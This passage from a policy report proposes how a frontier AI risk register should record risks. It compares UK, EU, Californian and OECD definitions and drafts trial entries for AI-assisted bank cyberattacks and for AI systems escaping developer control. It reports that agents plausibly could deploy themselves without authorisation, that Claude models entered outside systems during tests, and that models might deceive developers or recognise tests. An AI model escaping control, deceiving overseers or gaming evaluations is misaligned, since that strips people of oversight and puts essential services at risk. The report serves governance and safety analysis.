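If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great damage, the argument for their safety weakens as they become more capable. If Anthropic really is improving its models twice as fast as before, a review that would once have stayed useful for a year may be out of date after six months.

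Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based the October review only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Examples found only in the internal report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the evidence in the public report suggested.

METR had far more access for its November study, but the public saw less of the evidence. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, because faster progress could increase the danger METR was studying. METR listed what it had seen but could not discuss, including key measurements, estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks. Readers can tell what kind of evidence is missing, but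 they have to trust METR's judgement about what it means.

Several facts affect how much of that trust is justified. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

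Heavy redaction is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an earlier exercise on the danger of AI agents acting without authorisation inside the companies that build them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since evidence about faster research is worth more to a rival than evidence about gaps in monitoring. When METR is the only outside reader, no second group can tell whether it has misread the evidence. A public authority with a duty of confidentiality could inspect the withheld material without publishing it, as chemical regulators do with trade secrets.

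## What a frontier AI risk register should record

An authority that has inspected confidential evidence about AI has to tell banks, hospitals and the public what it concluded. It can do so with a risk register, a list, kept up to date, that records each risk's likelihood, its impact, the evidence for it and who is responsible for it. Officials designing one for frontier AI can borrow from Britain's national register, the EU's code for AI developers, a Californian law and the work of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that tracks AI incidents.

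### Britain's register of national emergencies

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. Each of its 95 entries describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic scenario, for example, assumes that up to half the population falls ill. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, the department responsible for a risk also scores it, and panels of outside experts then challenge the scores.

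Likelihood has five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Impact runs from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic) and reflects the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, such as human welfare, essential services and the economy. Officials assess accidents and natural disasters over five years but malicious acts over only two, because those threats change faster. This affects comparisons between entries. For example, an attack with a 12% chance in two years would have about a 27% chance over five if the danger stayed constant, which would move it into the highest band.

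A scenario doesn't need to have happened before to be included in the register. For example, the government gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen a likelihood of 5–25% and the highest impact score.

The register covers acute risks, meaning sudden events that need an emergency response. The UK Government assesses slower problems separately, and its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them, including AI. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. The following week, technology minister Narayan (2026) acknowledged in a separate answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*, that many experts take the possibility of losing control seriously. The guide to the July edition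 doesn't mention a loss-of-control scenario.

AI does affect the scores of other entries, because departments must show how chronic risks could worsen acute ones. According to the guide, AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes several new cyber entries, including an attack on data centres that could kill up to 200 people and cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

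Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for gradual changes, such as growing dependence on a few suppliers. It makes less sense for an AI system that escapes its developer's control within hours, because the chronic label leaves emergency planners with no worst case to prepare for.

### Definitions in Europe and California

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's voluntary code of practice, a developer lists the risks that could stem from its model, using evidence from similar models, past incidents and near misses. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. Whatever it decides, it must also assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

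For each systemic risk, the developer writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates the probability and severity of harm, either as numbers or in phrases such as "probability: unlikely". The developer also divides model capabilities into measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not reached, and forecasts when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. Where data are too poor for a complete assessment, the code invokes the precautionary principle and requires developers to consider research trends. A developer can therefore identify a risk before any model has shown the ability to cause it.

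California's law is narrower. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

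- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Under this definition, a thousand separate AI-assisted frauds of $2 million each would not count, although the losses would total $2 billion. A cyberattack in which criminals closely directed the model apparently would not count either. The law also excludes falls in share prices from its damage figure, so the figure could omit some of the losses from a financial crisis.

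Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve actual harm. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The OECD's definitions are the broadest. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an "AI incident" as an event in which AI leads to harm, such as an injury, a violation of rights or the disruption of critical infrastructure. An "AI hazard" is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. The paper classes near misses as hazards, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats them as incidents, so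 two databases could classify the same near miss differently.

Plausibility is a low standard, and the OECD's public monitor applies it to events reported in the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor finds these events in articles from international outlets. In the OECD's *EU and Swiss Authorities Assess Cybersecurity Risks of Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*, an AI-generated assessment classes Mythos as a hazard because it could plausibly lead to attacks on financial systems, though none had occurred. Officials can learn from such an entry what journalists are reporting, but it contains no independent test of the model.

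| | What it covers | Evidence required | Legal duties for AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register | Emergencies with a national impact | A plausible scenario that officials score and experts challenge | None |
| EU code | Systemic risks from the most advanced models | Model tests, incident data and forecasts | The code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce these risks are binding |
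| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks from frontier models | A "foreseeable and material" risk, with no stated probability | Large developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| OECD | Events that have caused harm or plausibly could | Plausibility, which the monitor judges from news reports | None |

### A cyberattack that halts payments

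The two trial entries below are this report's own illustrations, and no authority has adopted them. They apply the tests of the five views: whether harm is likely enough to outweigh the drawbacks of listing, whether there is a serious hazard, whether there is an early signal and officials could withdraw the listing, whether a measurable proxy has crossed a threshold, and whether general defences would be too weak.

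One entry is an AI-assisted cyberattack that halts payments at several banks, the kind of danger that prompted the European Systemic Risk Board's warning. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) reports that the latest models completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's harder simulated attacks on company networks. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish a task that would take a human expert about 12 hours. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that a model could reliably attack a well-defended bank.

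By 22 May, Anthropic had also used Mythos to identify 23,019 candidate flaws in real open-source programs and had reported 1,596 to their maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its usual number. Defenders made these discoveries, but attackers with similar models could look for the same flaws.

The Bank's worst-case scenario includes disruption to payments, trading and settlement, though the Bank does not give this scenario a probability. The IMF also warns about the danger from shared infrastructure and common suppliers.

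*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) offers a way to estimate the missing probability. Analysts estimate how many attackers there are, how often they attack, how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do. They start with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI.

Here is an example with invented figures. Twenty groups each make two attempts in two years, and without AI each attempt has a 0.1% chance of halting payments at several banks. If the 40 attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^40, or about 4%. Experts think AI raises the chance per attempt to between 0.15% and 0.6%, which raises the total to between 6% and 21%. AI therefore adds between 2 and 17 percentage points. Recording only the total would overstate AI's contribution, because the total includes the 4% risk that existed without it.

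| Test | Result | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm likely, listing worth its cost | Partly passes | Asking banks to prepare is cheap and useful against any attacker | A real estimate of likelihood |
| Serious hazard | Passes | Simulated attacks; flaws found in real software | Tests against active defenders |
| Early signal, listing easy to withdraw | Passes | Models already find flaws at scale; officials could end extra preparations | Agreed grounds for withdrawal |
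| Measurable proxy | Partly passes | Training compute identifies many advanced models; contract registers show which suppliers banks share | A threshold for skill at cyberattacks |
| General defences too weak | Not shown | Faster patching and tested backups help against any attack | Evidence that well-prepared banks would still fail |

### An AI system outside its developer's control

The other entry is an AI system that acts at scale outside its developer's control. It might copy itself onto computers the developer does not run, and keep operating after the developer tries to stop it.

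METR's May report concluded that the leading AI agents inside companies plausibly had the means to start unauthorised deployments of themselves, but could not do so robustly. The Bank of England takes this as a sign that the models still struggle to operate reliably and covertly in demanding real conditions, but warns against assuming this will last, because the skills the models lack are closely related to ones that have improved quickly.

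In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude models entered outside systems during tests. This shows that a developer's controls can fail, but not that a model would try to escape or could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

| Test | Result | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm likely, listing worth its cost | Not shown | Many experts take the danger seriously | A well-founded estimate of likelihood and of what a listing would prevent |
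| Serious hazard | Partly passes | METR found that agents plausibly had the means, but not robustly | Tests of whether a model can persist while people try to remove it |
| Early signal, listing easy to withdraw | Passes | Four real intrusions during tests; officials could end extra reporting | Comparable incident data from other developers |
| Measurable proxy | Partly passes | Training compute identifies many of the models concerned | A measure of how well a developer can detect and stop its own agents |
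| General defences too weak | Not shown | Better network security would hinder any intruder | Evidence about whether people could recover control |

The five views disagree about which tests matter, so officials should not simply count the passes. Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on the action. The evidence for the payments entry is strong enough to justify requiring banks to prepare, but no test has shown that restricting the models would work better. The case for restrictions is even weaker for loss of control. There is a good case for outside testing and incident reports, which cost much less and would supply most of the missing evidence.

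### Fields for a useful entry

| Field | Halted payments | AI outside its developer's control |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism of harm | Attackers use a model to exploit a flaw in software that several banks share, before the banks can repair it | Agents copy themselves to outside computers and keep acting after the developer tries to stop them |
| Grade of evidence | Laboratory result for the attack; field evidence for finding flaws; argument for the spread between banks | Laboratory result for some of the skills; field incidents for unauthorised access; argument for survival at scale |
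| Likelihood range and its source | 6–21% in two years, against 4% without AI (invented figures; a real entry would name the experts and the method) | No reliable estimate; record the range experts give and how many decline to give one |
| Worst case | Five large banks cannot make payments for several days | Agents disrupt essential services in several countries for weeks |
| Burden of proof | The supervisor must justify the listing; banks must show they can recover | The authority must justify the listing; the developer must show it can detect and stop its agents |
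| Action triggered | Faster patching and recovery exercises | Outside testing and incident reports |
| Review date | In three months | In three months, or sooner if a much more capable model appears |
| Findings that would remove the entry | Leading models repeatedly fail against defended copies of bank networks, and banks repair urgent flaws before attackers can use them | Outside testers with full access repeatedly find that developers can stop their agents, including agents that try to hide |
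| Responsible owner | The bank supervisor | The AI regulator |

The entry should grade the evidence for each step in the mechanism separately. If the payments attack had the single grade "laboratory result", readers would not see that the spread between banks is supported by argument rather than experiment. The European Systemic Risk Board's warning had a similar weakness because it left out the caveats of the Board's analysts.

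The register should describe the worst case specifically enough for people to check its cost. The UK Government's *The value of resilience* models a one-in-100 ransomware loss of nearly £466 million for a large financial firm. Five such losses would total about £2.3 billion, not counting the harm to customers and businesses that could not pay their bills. This total is only a rough guide to scale because the £466 million figure is for a different kind of attack.

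An entry should state the action it supports, so that officials who later want a stronger measure reassess the evidence instead of relying on the old listing. The burden of proof can also change with the measure. A bank supervisor can reasonably ask a bank to show that its backups work, but the bank can't show that no foreign group is planning an attack.

The removal field records which findings would end the case for concern, so that a listing does not last by default. The EU code already calls for developers to do the reverse, by describing the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. Findings that would end the case for concern are harder to specify for loss of control, because a model that passes a test may have recognised that it was being tested. A few good results might justify a longer gap between reviews, with removal only after different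 testers reach the same conclusion.

Someone other than the owner should also check whether an entry is still accurate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) separates four responsibilities within a developer: overseeing a risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A public register could similarly have one body maintain an entry and another check it.

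### False precision

Many people distrust numerical scores for events that have never happened. A figure of 10% can look like a measurement when it is only the average of a few experts' guesses, and officials may forget the assumptions behind it. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which draws on the academy's review of the UK's method, recommends using scenarios to explore uncertainty.

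Words can mislead just as easily. Infosecurity Magazine describes the register's 5–25% band as "highly unlikely", while the government's guide calls the same band "High". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* argues for numbers because they let experts see where they disagree and refine their estimates together. In the payments example, experts could debate the number of attackers separately from the chance that an attack succeeds. They may not need to agree on one figure, since every estimate from 6% to 21% exceeds the 1% threshold for cheap preparations.

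The objection applies more strongly to multiplying the scores. Suppose each step on the impact scale means ten times as much damage. A 3% chance of 10,000 units of damage has a likelihood score of 3 and an impact score of 4, while a 15% chance of 1,000 units has a likelihood score of 4 and an impact score of 3. Both products are 12, but the expected damage is 300 units in the first case and 150 in the second. A register should therefore show likelihood and impact separately, and enter "no reliable estimate" where experts have no basis for a number.

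### Long lists

A register can also become so long that nobody acts on it. The UK government's register has 95 entries, so the government highlights a dozen groups of especially significant risks and gives examples of how to prepare for six "spotlight" risks. It also plans for consequences that many risks share, such as the loss of essential services. These steps help readers choose what to work on, though officials still have to keep the other entries up to date.

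A frontier AI risk register can be shorter if it lists mechanisms of harm instead of models, because many models above the EU's compute threshold would pose the same few dangers. For example, one entry on attacks against shared banking software could cover every model able to carry them out, with each model's test results attached.

The register's length should depend partly on how many entries staff can review. If ten analysts each work 44 weeks a year and a review takes one analyst two weeks, they can complete 220 reviews a year, enough to review 55 entries every three months or 110 entries every six months. Six months between reviews may be too long for frontier AI.

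If the register is short, readers may take a missing entry as a sign of safety. Officials could keep cases with weaker evidence on a public watch list that triggers no duties, and remove each case if nobody finds better evidence by a date set for that case.
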